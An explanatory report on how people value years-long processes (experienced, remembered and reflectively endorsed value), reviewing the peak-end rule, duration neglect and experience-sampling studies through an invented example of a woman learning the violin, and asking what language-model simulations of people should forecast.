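# Experienced, remembered and reflectively endorsed value of years-long processes: what a simulation of a person should forecast

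## Three ways to value a process that lasts years

Ruth, an invented adult who has never played an instrument, is deciding whether to begin five years of violin lessons and wants to know how she will value them. She could value them in at least three ways: by how the hours feel while she plays, by how good the whole course seems when she looks back on it, or by the judgment she would stand by after weighing what the course gave her against what she gave up for it. These valuations can disagree. Ruth may dislike most evenings of the first two years, remember the course warmly after a good final recital, and still conclude, on reflection, that she should have spent the evenings with her children.

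In this report, a process is an activity or relationship that unfolds over years and that people value as a whole, such as violin lessons or a friendship. Researchers have recently begun to build language-model simulations of particular people. Anyone who asks such a simulation how Ruth will value her lessons has to decide which of the answers it should forecast.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word "utility" for pleasure and pain. Economists later came to infer utility from what people choose, and most of them stopped asking how the chosen thing felt. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued that felt utility can be measured and can differ from the utility inferred from choices. They distinguished the pleasure of an instant, the total over an episode, the remembered evaluation, the prediction beforehand and the weight an outcome carries in a decision.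 They had no term for a considered verdict, but they left room for one, because their analysis applies only where somebody has already judged separately that pleasure and pain are what matter.

### Experienced, remembered and reflectively endorsed value

Experienced value is the sum or average of how the moments of a process feel while they happen. It is calculated from moment ratings, which are a person's reports of how good or bad the present moment feels. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis phrase the question as "how good or bad is your experience now?" They estimate that if a moment lasts up to three seconds, a waking day holds some 20,000 of them and a seventy-year life more than 500 million. Nobody can rate them all, so researchers use experience sampling, which means asking people at random times of day, usually by phone, how they feel right then. Ruth would give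 a rating whenever her phone buzzed during a lesson or at practice. She would never have to remember anything or judge the course as a whole, because the researchers would combine her ratings.

Remembered value is the overall rating a person gives a process from memory, without reviewing the record. Kahneman and Riis illustrate how it can differ from experienced value with a music lover who listens happily to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disk makes a shocking noise. People say that such an ending ruined the experience, but it ruined only the memory, because the half hour of pleasure had already taken place. The peak-end rule, discussed later, is the finding that people looking back rely heavily on the most intense and the last moments. Kahneman once thought, roughly, that remembered value was just a poor measurement of experienced value. He and Riis withdrew that view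 because memories guide decisions and people care deeply about the story of their lives.

Reflectively endorsed value is the verdict a person stands by after considering the facts of the process, the reasons for and against it, and the alternatives. Like remembered value, it usually comes late, and the two are easy to confuse, but they differ in what the person does before answering. If a friend asks Ruth over dinner how the violin years were and she replies "wonderful", that is a remembered value. If she first reads her old practice diary, looks at what the lessons cost, thinks about what else she could have done with the time and waits until the next day to answer, that is a reflectively endorsed value, even if her answer is still "wonderful".

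Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a more formal definition, written for AI systems that influence what their users want. They judge the whole course of events, τ, by the preferences the person holds at the end, θ_T. Her dissatisfaction, D(τ; θ_T), is high if she would now prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and low if she stably endorses what happened. This allows for things that feel hard at the time but that people later affirm, which is much of the reason to have such a concept. But the definition specifies whose standpoint counts and little about how carefully she must have thought. Ruth's dissatisfaction could be low simply because she had never looked at the bills. Kanwal and Tran deal with factual error in a separate condition, whereas the definition used here includes the facts, reasons and alternatives.

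According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a proposal for using guided reflection to tell an AI system what a user values, people in new situations often form their preferences by reflecting, and prompts to consider trade-offs produce more stable statements of what they want. If so, Ruth may not have a considered verdict until she has reflected. Forecasting that verdict would then mean predicting the result of an exercise she may never do.

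### What she expects and what she chooses

Before her first lesson, Ruth has an expectation of how much she will enjoy the course. That expectation can be wrong about any of the three values, and a simulation that reproduced it perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes. Kahneman and colleagues report two experiments in which people repeatedly ate the same ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or listened to the same music, for a week and could not forecast how their liking for it would change. Ruth's forecast has to cover five years. The same paper suggests one source of error, which is that people judge a lasting state by imagining the transition into it. Most people are surprised to learn that lottery winners are not particularly happy, perhaps because they picture the day of the win. Ruth might likewise picture the day she brings the violin home.

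Her choices are another measure, and they can fail to reflect what she experienced. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters. One toaster works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand back, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters. Anyone who inferred their value from his choices would rate them equal.

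Ruth's memory is normal, but her choices don't depend only on how she values the lessons. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent, make people persist in failing courses of action even when they would do better to stop. If Ruth is still taking lessons in the fourth year, the reason may be what she paid for the violin. Attendance records are far easier to obtain than any of the three values, but they show only that she continued.

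### Why researchers consider simulating people

The experiments that established the difference between experience and memory used short episodes. Kahneman and colleagues describe film clips of about 45 or 120 seconds, a hand in cold water for 60 or 90 seconds, and colonoscopies that lasted 23 minutes on average. They acknowledge that the participants were passive and that no episode combined pleasant and unpleasant moments.

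Learning the violin differs in all of these ways. Ruth takes an active part, good and bad moments alternate, and her growing skill changes how the same activity feels, so a scale she hated playing in her first year is a warm-up by her fifth. A friendship needs a second person with feelings of their own and a past the two have built together. An experimenter can't supply either in an afternoon, and it would be wrong to assign Ruth a friend and then make the friend ill. An experiment that included all of this would take five years of Ruth's life.

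Some researchers follow people as they live. One of the longest efforts, Americans' Changing Lives, surveyed the same panel of people in the United States six times in 33 years, in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019 (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026, *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*). A five-year friendship could begin and end between the 2001 and 2011 rounds without any interviewer asking about it.

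More frequent questions would catch the friendship, but participants drop out of studies that require them to return at scheduled intervals, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a survey of methods for studying how people interact with AI over time. Ming (2025), in *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation*, notes that studies that follow a group of people through life are immensely expensive and run across generations. Short trials are cheaper but end before the outcomes arrive. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), in connection with AI support for mental health, also raises the question of whether anyone should collect such data from people in distress at all.

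AI developers have their own reason to want an answer. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers tune conversational assistants largely on signs of immediate satisfaction, such as conversation ratings, which miss slow effects on skills and relationships. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Satisfaction scores collected after each session could easily have reflected the productivity gain but not the loss of expertise.

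Simulation could shorten the wait. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes the appeal as lower cost, less time and access to interventions that are otherwise hard to study, although its own experiment broadly found what the title states. The savings are large. Ming ran 10,000 simulated lives, each planned to reach age 65, for about $1,900, or 19 cents a life.

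But those lives belonged to composite characters that Ming built from social background, personality scores and similar details, so they can't be checked against the lives of real people. The simulation did reproduce known correlations from long-term research, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the program also gave the model findings from a collection of 3,917 research articles as it ran. The low price explains why researchers are interested, but it doesn't affect whether a forecast about Ruth would be right.

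### How a simulation of a person works

A simulation of a person, also called a digital twin, is a language model that is given information about one real person and told to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 adults in the United States. Each participant talked for about two hours with an automated voice interviewer about their childhood, family, work and opinions, then filled in surveys. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

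To simulate one participant, the researchers put that person's material into the prompt, the text a language model processes before it replies, with an instruction to imitate them. Then they asked a question whose answer they had held back. This basic version involves no retraining, so everything specific to the person is in the prompt. Sometimes the interview contains the answer in another form, and sometimes the model has to infer it. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

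The researchers compared each simulated reply with the participant's real answer. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later and used their test-retest consistency as a benchmark. On survey questions, even the best prompted simulation fell short of that benchmark.

Ruth's case is harder because participants in that study could have answered the withheld questions on the day of the interview, while Ruth cannot yet know how five years of lessons will turn out. Ziems and colleagues set models a more similar task, which was to predict a person's answer in the 2019 round of Americans' Changing Lives from that person's answers in earlier rounds. They describe this kind of problem as still unsolved. A fair forecast for Ruth would likewise use only what someone could have known before the first lesson, so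 the prompt would exclude a page from her third-year diary, which would reveal part of the answer.

Two terms keep such a test honest. The target is the quantity a simulation has to forecast, and the criterion is the human record against which researchers check the forecast. For Park and colleagues the match was simple, because the target was a participant's answer to a survey question and the criterion was the answer that participant had given. Ruth's lessons offer several targets, and each needs its own record:

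- For experienced value, moment ratings from all five years.
- For remembered value, one overall rating that she gives from memory after the course has ended.
- For reflectively endorsed value, the verdict she reaches once she has gone through the facts, reasons and alternatives.

Suppose a researcher asks a simulation of Ruth how practice will feel and checks the reply against a questionnaire she filled in at the end of the course. If the two disagree, the researcher can't tell whether the simulation failed or whether it forecast her feelings correctly and she remembered them differently.

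### The running example

Ruth and the figures below are invented. The figures describe three processes in her life: the violin course, an easy friendship that ends in a quarrel, and a friendship that lasts through the friend's long illness. Each number is the average of her moment ratings for one year, on a scale from −5 (very bad) through 0 (neutral) to +5 (very good).

| Process | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
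|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin course | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Easy friendship that ends in a quarrel | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Friendship through a friend's long illness | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

Every year contains the same number of hours, so none of Ruth's years counts for more because of its length. Zero also has a fixed meaning: an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues argue that this neutral experience stays the same across situations, even when very different things produce it. Without some such anchor, it would make little sense to put a music lesson and a hospital visit on one scale.

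Yearly averages hide single moments. The −3 in the fourth year of the illness could cover many gloomy afternoons or a few terrible nights among ordinary days, and Ruth might remember the year quite differently in each case. The table also omits her reasons, including why she kept visiting that year, and she would need those to reach a considered verdict on the friendship.

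## Experienced value: adding up the moments

Adding up each row of Ruth's table gives 5 for the violin course, 10 for the easy friendship and 1 for the friendship through illness. These sums measure experienced value only if one year at +4 is worth as much as four years at +1 and the order of the years makes no difference. Kahneman and colleagues worked out what a person has to accept in order to add up feelings this way.

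### From moments to a total

They start from what a moment rating measures, which they call instant utility. Researchers might also measure it from bodily signals. A graph of Ruth's ratings over time is her utility profile.

They want to evaluate a temporally extended outcome, meaning one or more stretches of time that somebody treats as a unit. There can be gaps between the stretches. One of their examples is a safari in Kenya together with the later evenings of slides and storytelling. The violin course also qualifies, although it consists of hundreds of separate lessons and practice sessions.

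The value of the whole outcome is its total utility. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record the height of a person's pleasure, so that the happiness between two dates would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Kahneman and colleagues derived a rule of this kind from three axioms:

- Adding a neutral stretch of time, neither good nor bad, leaves the total unchanged.
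- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch with another that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

Anyone who accepts these axioms, along with a technical assumption about continuity, must rank outcomes by

V = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t. The function v converts ratings into values. It never falls as the ratings rise, and it gives neutral moments a value of zero. The conversion is there because Ruth's ratings may put her moments in the right order even if the steps between the numbers are unequal.

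A stronger axiom makes v unnecessary. It requires that raising two profiles by the same number of points, for the same length of time, never changes which is better. The total is then the plain integral of u(t). Ruth's years all contain the same number of hours, so this amounts to adding her yearly averages.

### What the assumptions exclude

Separability means that a stretch of time contributes the same amount to the total whatever comes before or after it, so there is no bonus for improvement and no penalty for decline. If Ruth's violin years had gone 4, 1, 1, 0, −1, the total would still be 5.

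Kahneman and Riis say that the many people who feel order must matter are thinking of the order of events. A strenuous tennis match is less fun straight after a rich lunch, but the player's ratings already include the lost enjoyment. Their other example is a 60-year-old woman about whom we know only that she was much happier in one decade, her thirties or her forties, than in the other. They see no compelling reason why it should matter which decade was happier.

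Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, considers separability the theory's weakest point. In his example, John rates a football game 6 and the beer afterwards 7, for a total of 13. If John drinks the beer first, he rates it 5 and the game −3, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev concludes that separability holds only for episodes far enough apart in time.

But John's ratings differ between the two evenings, so the example doesn't contradict separability. It would only if the same 6 and 7 added up to something other than 13 in the opposite order. The example does show that a forecaster can't take a rating from one point in a process and move it to another. Ruth could not have had her fifth-year evenings first, because she couldn't yet play. Someone who prefers the rising course even when both courses contain the same ratings cares about the shape of the story as well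 as how its moments feel.

Time neutrality means that every moment has the same weight, whenever it happens. This excludes discounting, the usual practice in economics of counting later outcomes for less. If Ruth counted each year at 70 percent of the year before, the violin course would fall from 5 to about 0.8 and the friendship through illness would rise from 1 to about 1.7, reversing their order. Kahneman and colleagues argue that discounting makes sense only from the position of someone about to choose, for whom the near future matters more. A total covers the whole profile, so the date of the evaluation doesn't affect it.

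Mitrouchev objects that people may have personal reasons to weight some hours more than others. A man might care more about his evenings with his cat than about his mornings at work. Mitrouchev contrasts this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday, and so would choose an agonizing operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on a Wednesday. In Parfit's view, the day of the week gives the man no reason for this preference.

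Giving Ruth's final recital extra weight because it affects other moments in her life would count some of its importance twice, since those moments are already in the total. Kahneman and Riis discuss a similar case, a college graduation. People look forward to it and remember it for years, and it may change their circumstances, so it affects how they feel at many other moments.

The scale also needs a true zero. If Ruth's ratings all ran one point too high, her five-year violin course would gain 5 points, while a two-year hobby would gain only 2. This error favors whatever lasts longest. Kahneman and colleagues defend the neutral point by comparing it with temperature. A person who puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a warmer pail eventually reports that neither hand feels hot or cold.

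Mitrouchev doubts that the neutral point stays fixed over a lifetime. Someone who becomes rich enough for caviar may rate tuna lower than she used to. Her lower rating is correct if she really enjoys tuna less, but if she enjoys it as much as ever and has become a harsher judge, her ratings are no longer comparable. The same uncertainty applies to Ruth, who in her fifth year may give a 0 to the sort of practice session she would have given a 2 in her first. Kahneman and colleagues concede that the scale probably doesn't hold between infancy and adulthood, but they don't say how much change within adult life would make it fail.

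### Totals and averages

The table below shows how each total builds up. The last column gives the mean, which is the five-year total divided by five.

| Process | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 | After year 4 | After year 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin course | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Easy friendship that ends in a quarrel | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| Friendship through a friend's long illness | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |

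Ruth's running total for the violin doesn't get back to zero until the end of her third year, and four of her five points come from the last year. If she is likely to quit early, a forecast that assumes she finishes the course will mislead her.

The total and the mean always rank processes of equal length the same way, but they can disagree when the lengths differ. If the easy friendship had ended after three years, its total would have been 9 and its mean 3. A fourth year at +2 raises the total to 11 but lowers the mean to 2.75, so that year leaves Ruth better off by the total and worse off by the mean.

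The mean also gives odd results in other cases. A neutral sixth year of violin would leave the total at 5 but lower the mean to about 0.83. If two years average −2, adding a third at −1 raises the mean, although Ruth has had another bad year. Kahneman and Riis treat the mean as a convenient substitute for the total, which works for periods of equal length. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) uses both, evaluating an episode by the integral and a person's happiness over a period by the average.

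The conflict disappears once the comparison includes whatever would fill the freed time. Suppose Ruth had ended the easy friendship after three years and spent the fourth year's hours on something she rated 2.5. Her four-year total would be 11.5 instead of 11, and her mean would be higher too. Answering whether to stop therefore also requires a forecast of the alternative.

Uneven steps on the scale are harder to deal with. Suppose each year's rating applies to every moment of that year, and a year at +4 is so much better than a year at +3 that v gives it a value of 10. The violin course then scores 11 and overtakes the easy friendship. But no choice of v can rank the friendship through illness above the easy one, because if each friendship's years are sorted from worst to best, the easy friendship has the higher rating at every position.

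One way to find v is to ask people for trade-offs in time. Kahneman and Riis mention such judgments from health research, for example that ten years of survival on dialysis are worth eight in perfect health. Ruth could say how many hours at +1 she would accept in place of one hour at +4. But her answer would be a considered judgment, which adds a little evaluation to a measure that was attractive mainly because it required none from her.

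### Collecting the ratings

Random timing matters in experience sampling because about a tenth of the calls will then come during an activity that takes up a tenth of someone's waking hours. If Ruth chose when to report, she might write mostly after good lessons.

Random calls rarely come during a hobby, however. Suppose Ruth plays the violin for four of her roughly 112 waking hours a week and gets five calls a day. About one call in 28 will come while she is playing, or 65 a year. If her ratings typically vary by 2 points around the year's average, the sampling error is about a quarter of a point, small enough to distinguish her second year (0) from her third (1). But she would have to answer some 9,100 calls over five years.

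Sampling for two weeks in each quarter would cut that to 1,400, but it would leave about ten violin ratings a year and an error of roughly 0.6, which is too large for the same comparison. Calling her only when she picks up the violin would be much more efficient, but it would miss how the lessons affect the rest of her week.

Ruth would also need to log her hours, since the total depends on how long she played as well as how it felt. The researchers would have to watch for missing reports that aren't random. If Ruth ignores her phone on bad days, her average will be too high, and moments during recitals will be missing because she won't answer it then. Kahneman and colleagues note that in several studies, having to report feelings during an episode had little or no effect on how people evaluated it afterwards. But those episodes were short, and thousands of interruptions over five years could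 have more effect.

The day reconstruction method is less demanding than experience sampling. Participants divide the previous day into episodes. For each one, they record when it began and ended, what they were doing, where they were, who was with them, and how strongly they felt each of several emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), which introduced the method, found that the reports of 909 employed women corresponded closely to established results from experience sampling.

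Kahneman and Riis report that, among 1,018 women, average enjoyment was 4.68 when they were socializing with friends, 2.97 when they were commuting alone and 2.15 when their only activity was dealing with their boss. Enjoyment at work was 3.96 for women under little time pressure and 2.88 for women under a lot of it, so the same activity can feel quite different depending on its conditions.

For Ruth, the method has the advantage that it records durations and covers moments when she couldn't pick up a phone. But she would be relying on memory, although only overnight, and a scale that starts at "not at all" has no neutral midpoint. If the researchers only added up enjoyment scores, no hour could lower the total, and every long process would look good. They would have to subtract her negative feelings or ask separately whether each episode was good or bad overall.

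Kahneman and Riis suggest asking, more simply, whether the person wants the present situation to continue or is impatient for it to end. This question applies equally to boredom, pain and deep absorption. The answer depends partly on what comes next, so Ruth may want practice to go on because she dreads the washing-up.

### Practice that pays off later

Ruth's first year of practice averages −1, but it makes her fifth year possible. In experienced value, the dull scales count against the course when she plays them, and the skill counts in its favor whenever it makes a later moment better. A record that stopped after two years would miss the benefit entirely, and even five years might be too short if she goes on playing with friends for decades.

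A skill that never makes any moment feel better adds no experienced value. *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) illustrates the problem with this measure using the Vincent van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master his craft and was never rewarded for it. His moments may have felt worse than those of people with unremarkable lives, yet he might still have preferred his own life to a happy, ordinary one.

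Kahneman and colleagues can accept this, because they apply their theory only where someone has already judged that feelings are the right standard. But it matters how often people would make that judgment about their own lives. Mitrouchev quotes a 2018 newspaper interview in which Daniel Kahneman said he had gradually become convinced that people want to be satisfied with their lives, and that most of them aren't interested in happiness as he had defined it. His change of mind doesn't prove that he was wrong before, but it carries some weight because he had done the most to develop the measure.

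### Hours apart and uncertain edges

A friendship also affects the hours friends spend apart. Suppose Ruth spends 200 hours with her ill friend in the fourth year, and those hours average −3, for a total of −600 points. She is awake for about 5,600 other hours that year. If worry lowers her average in those hours by just a tenth of a point, it subtracts another 560 points, so an effect too small to notice on any given afternoon nearly doubles the loss. In the easy friendship, the comfort of having someone to call could add up in the same way.

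Experience sampling would record Ruth's mood during those other hours, but not how much of it was due to her friend. Read gives the example of a party. The guest enjoys the invitation beforehand and the memories afterwards, and during the party may be thinking about a new puppy or a medical test. Scoring the party requires separating these influences, but measuring the happiness of a whole stretch of life does not.

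Read proposes two conditions for trusting the total as a guide to which outcome is better. One is comprehensiveness, meaning that the rating captures everything relevant about how the moment feels. Patients who rated their pain during a colonoscopy may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. Likewise, if Ruth gets a phone prompt to rate how much she is enjoying her lesson, she may rate the music and leave out her worry about her friend. Raters should therefore be asked about the whole moment.

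The other condition is personal independence, which means the outcome would contribute the same amount to any life and change nothing outside its own boundaries. Read couldn't think of a case that meets it. Researchers can widen the boundaries to include more consequences, but some will always fall outside unless the outcome is the person's entire life.

Where Ruth's processes begin and end is open to argument. The violin course could begin with her first lesson or with the weeks she spent looking forward to it, and end with the last lesson or the last time she ever plays. Leaving out the year of the quarrel raises the value of the easy friendship from 10 to 11, while counting several years of hurt afterwards could lower it considerably. Kahneman and colleagues allow an outcome to include later episodes, as with the safari slides, but give no rule for deciding which ones to include.

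Read's standard is probably too strict for forecasting. A researcher can fix the window in advance, count all of Ruth's waking hours within it, and compare five years with the violin to five years without. The researcher then doesn't have to decide which feelings to attribute to the violin. But Ruth will live only one of those two lives, so there will be no ratings from the other. She can supply the ratings to check a narrower forecast of how she will feel while playing, although that forecast leaves out much of what the course does to her life.

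### Pleasure and purpose

On a bad afternoon in the fourth year of her friend's illness, Ruth might rate the moment −3 and also feel that there is nowhere she would rather be. A single rating of pleasure would leave out the second feeling. White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, adapted the day reconstruction method to cover thoughts as well as feelings. They found that people considered some activities, including work and time with children, rewarding even though they were relatively low in pleasure. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, work was rated the most rewarding, and time with children was not far behind. Commuting scored low on both pleasure and reward.

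Kahneman and Riis reply to the general objection by pointing out that people know when they are absorbed in something and when they are killing time, and much prefer to be absorbed. Engagement, intimacy, purpose, boredom and futility are therefore all features of moments, and people can report them on the spot. Ruth could answer a second question on her phone about how worthwhile the moment feels.

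The reply works, but it doesn't settle how to combine the answers. Suppose Ruth's yearly ratings of worth add up to 14 for the friendship through illness and 4 for the easy friendship. If worth counts as much as pleasure, the friendship through illness scores higher, 15 to 14. If worth counts half as much, the easy friendship scores higher, 12 to 8. The two tie when worth has a weight of 0.9, and we can't tell from the ratings whether the right weight is above or below that. Kahneman and Riis leave open the question of how to weigh mastery against enjoyment.

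White and Dolan's participants rated their activities when reconstructing the day, so it is unclear whether a parent found the evening rewarding at the time or only concluded afterwards that it had been. Ratings collected during the activity would help separate the two, but they could not include worth that depends on something Ruth learns later. If her friend tells her after the five years that the visits were what kept her going, Ruth's ratings from those afternoons stay the same.

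## Remembered value: peaks, endings and neglected duration

Ruth forms her remembered value of the violin years only when someone asks how they were and she combines whatever comes to mind into one rating. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) compared two accounts of how people form such ratings.

### Snapshots instead of a film

If memory works like a photo album, Ruth judges the course by recalling a few moments and averaging the feelings attached to them. Snapshots don't show how long a moment lasted, so a person who judges from them will tend to leave duration out. If Ruth could instead replay the whole course and add up how it felt, a dull year would count for a full year.

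In the simplest version of the snapshot model, two moments get all the weight and the rest get none:

R = (u_peak + u_end) / 2

In this formula, known as the peak-end rule, R is the remembered value, u_peak is the rating of the most intense moment and u_end is the rating of the last one. The two weights need not be equal, but they add up to one however long the episode lasts. The rule implies duration neglect because the episode's length does not appear in it.

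The rule conflicts with the principle that extra pain makes an experience worse and extra pleasure makes it better, which seems hard to deny. Fredrickson and Kahneman call this principle temporal monotonicity. They describe an earlier experiment in which people judged somebody else's discomfort from ratings taken five minutes apart. Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. The total rises from 15 to 19, but the peak-end score falls from 8 to 6.

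To test the model on people's own feelings, Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students short, plotless film clips, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some unpleasant (an amputation). Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, then rated the whole clip. For pleasant clips, a student's overall ratings had an average correlation of 0.78 with the sum of peak and end, and 0.13 with duration. For unpleasant clips, the figures were 0.69 and 0.25. Once the researchers controlled for peak and end, the correlation with duration was close to zero for both kinds.

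The students noticed the difference in length and estimated, on average, that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones. Fredrickson and Kahneman concluded that people know how long an episode lasted but don't think of its length when they judge the episode.

### The cold-water experiment

A preference for more pain would be stronger evidence than a rating. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) told 32 male students to expect three trials with a hand in cold water. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose gradually to about 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and which hand went with each, and did not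 tell the students that the trials differed in length.

During each trial, the students reported their discomfort on a meter from 0 to 14. The average at 60 seconds was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. Over the last 30 seconds of the long trial, it fell by 2.65 points. If the 60-second mark was also the worst moment, the peak-end score is about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one, so the rule predicts that the long trial will leave the less unpleasant memory.

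The students then chose which trial to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69 percent) chose the long one, which nobody trying to minimize pain would have done. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had dropped by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 had felt little or no relief, and six of them chose the short trial and five the long one. The rule would predict a near-even split like this for people whose two trials ended equally badly.

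Most students also said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, though it contained all the pain of the short one and more. On average they correctly judged the long trial to be longer. In a second experiment, without the meter, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial, so moment-by-moment reporting had not caused the result.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake because they don't believe that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep his hand in the water. They allow that duration could matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than expected, and that the first moments may sometimes dominate the memory. Fredrickson and Kahneman urge caution about episodes that last days or months. They ask, for example, whether a prisoner who adapts from year to year will come to see the whole sentence as less bad.

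### Why the average has to be held constant

Many researchers have since tested the rule. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a correlation of 0.581 between peak-end scores and later evaluations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.487 to 0.661. Peak and end predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the variability did. Duration had essentially no effect.

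A correlation of 0.581 accounts for about a third of the variation in people's later evaluations. But Alaybek and colleagues found that the plain average of all the moments predicted those evaluations about as well. Their result is therefore strong evidence for duration neglect but much weaker evidence that people rely on peaks and ends instead of averaging.

The peak-end rule and simple averaging are hard to tell apart because they usually give similar results. Suppose one student rates nearly every moment of a month 5 and another rates nearly every moment 2. The first will have the higher peak, the higher end and the happier memory, even if both students form their memories by averaging. According to *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, Cojuharenco and Ryvkin showed that the two rules coincide when people differ from one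 another and feelings persist from one moment to the next. Both conditions are common in everyday life.

The remedy is to compare people who have the same average. Researchers fit an equation of this form:

R = a + b₁ × mean + b₂ × peak + b₃ × end

If people simply average their experience, b₂ and b₃ will be about zero. If b₂ is positive, then among people with the same average and the same ending, those with a higher peak remember the time as better.

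### Four weeks of everyday life

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, ran this test on four experience-sampling samples, three from Germany and one from Poland. Together the samples had 1,889 participants and 131,575 reports, about 70 per person. For four weeks, participants got four or five prompts a day and rated how happy they felt from 1 to 6. In two of the samples, the question was about their latest activity or social contact in the past hour, so those ratings were not quite immediate.

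After the four weeks, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy." In three of the samples, the researchers also asked each participant a more specific question, chosen at random: either how far they agreed that they had felt happy over the past four weeks, or what they thought their average response to the prompts had been.

The table gives the peak and end effects with the average held constant. The peak is the happiest single report, day or week. An effect of 0.13 means that if two people have the same average and ending, but one has a peak one standard deviation higher, that person's later rating is 0.13 standard deviations higher. An asterisk marks effects statistically distinguishable from zero.

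| Later question | Peak moment | End moment | Peak day | End day | Peak week | End week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general (1,889 people) | 0.13* | 0.14* | 0.19* | 0.14* | 0.17* | 0.13* |
| Happy over the past four weeks (411) | 0.02 | 0.10* | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.20* |
| Own average response (374) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15* | 0.04 | 0.21* | 0.05 |

Ten of the 18 effects pass the test, including all six for the question about happiness in general but only four of the 12 for the two questions about the four weeks. The general question had more than four times as many respondents as either of the others, which makes small effects easier to detect. Answering it also doesn't require remembering the four weeks. A person's happiest report may predict the answer partly because it reflects how readily that person uses the top of a scale.

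The effects are also small. Adding the peak and end moments to the average raised the explained variation in general happiness from 45.7 to 48.1 percent, and the average always had the largest effect. How closely memory followed the average depended on the wording of the question. When the average was the only predictor, its effect was 0.71 for people who estimated their own average response and 0.54 for people who rated the past four weeks. Scharbert and colleagues suggest that thinking back to the actual prompts helped people combine what they remembered. If so, Ruth's remembered value will depend partly on whether somebody asks "How were the violin years?" or "How did you usually feel when you practiced?"

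Peak and end weeks improved the predictions for all three questions, while single moments improved them for only one. One statistical reason is that a single report has to be a whole number from 1 to 6, so it distinguishes poorly between people, whereas a weekly average can take values in between. The other is that a week shares more data with the overall average. For someone who answered all 140 prompts, the peak moment is one report and the peak week contains 35. The correlation between peak and average was 0.57 for moments and 0.89 for weeks. With so much overlap, it is difficult to tell whether the peak week or the overall average accounts for the better predictions.

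Scharbert and colleagues also suggest that people may treat a wonderful week as better evidence of a good month than one wonderful moment. They argue that this could be a reasonable inference rather than a bias. Their data can't separate this psychological explanation from the statistical ones.

People also remembered the four weeks as happier than they had reported at the time, by about a third of a standard deviation. They remembered more anxiety and stress than they had reported, too. A forecast built only from Ruth's moment ratings could therefore rank her memories correctly but make them all too mild.

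### Studies that found no effect

Scharbert and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no significant peak or end effects after controlling for the average. Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2009) asked participants about a week, and Röcke and colleagues (2011) asked about a year. Both studies had fewer than 80 participants, so they could easily have missed effects as small as those in the table.

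*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a day reconstruction study that is harder to dismiss because it used three national samples. The duration-weighted average of a day's feelings best predicted how people rated the day, and people largely ignored how it ended. The paper also suggests that the peak-end rule works better for intense episodes, such as immersion in ice water, endoscopy and childbirth, than for ordinary ones.

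There is also some doubt about whether people judge an experience from remembered snapshots. Mason, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, showed people sequences of seven numbers that stood for amounts of money. Participants recalled as many numbers as they could and bid for another draw from the sequence. Overall, the average of all the numbers shown predicted their bids much better than the average of the numbers they recalled. They had apparently kept some impression of the whole sequence, including parts they could no longer retrieve. However, the recalled numbers predicted bids better when participants did the recall task first. Bidding the true average also earned the most money, so participants had more reason to average than Ruth will have at a dinner with friends.

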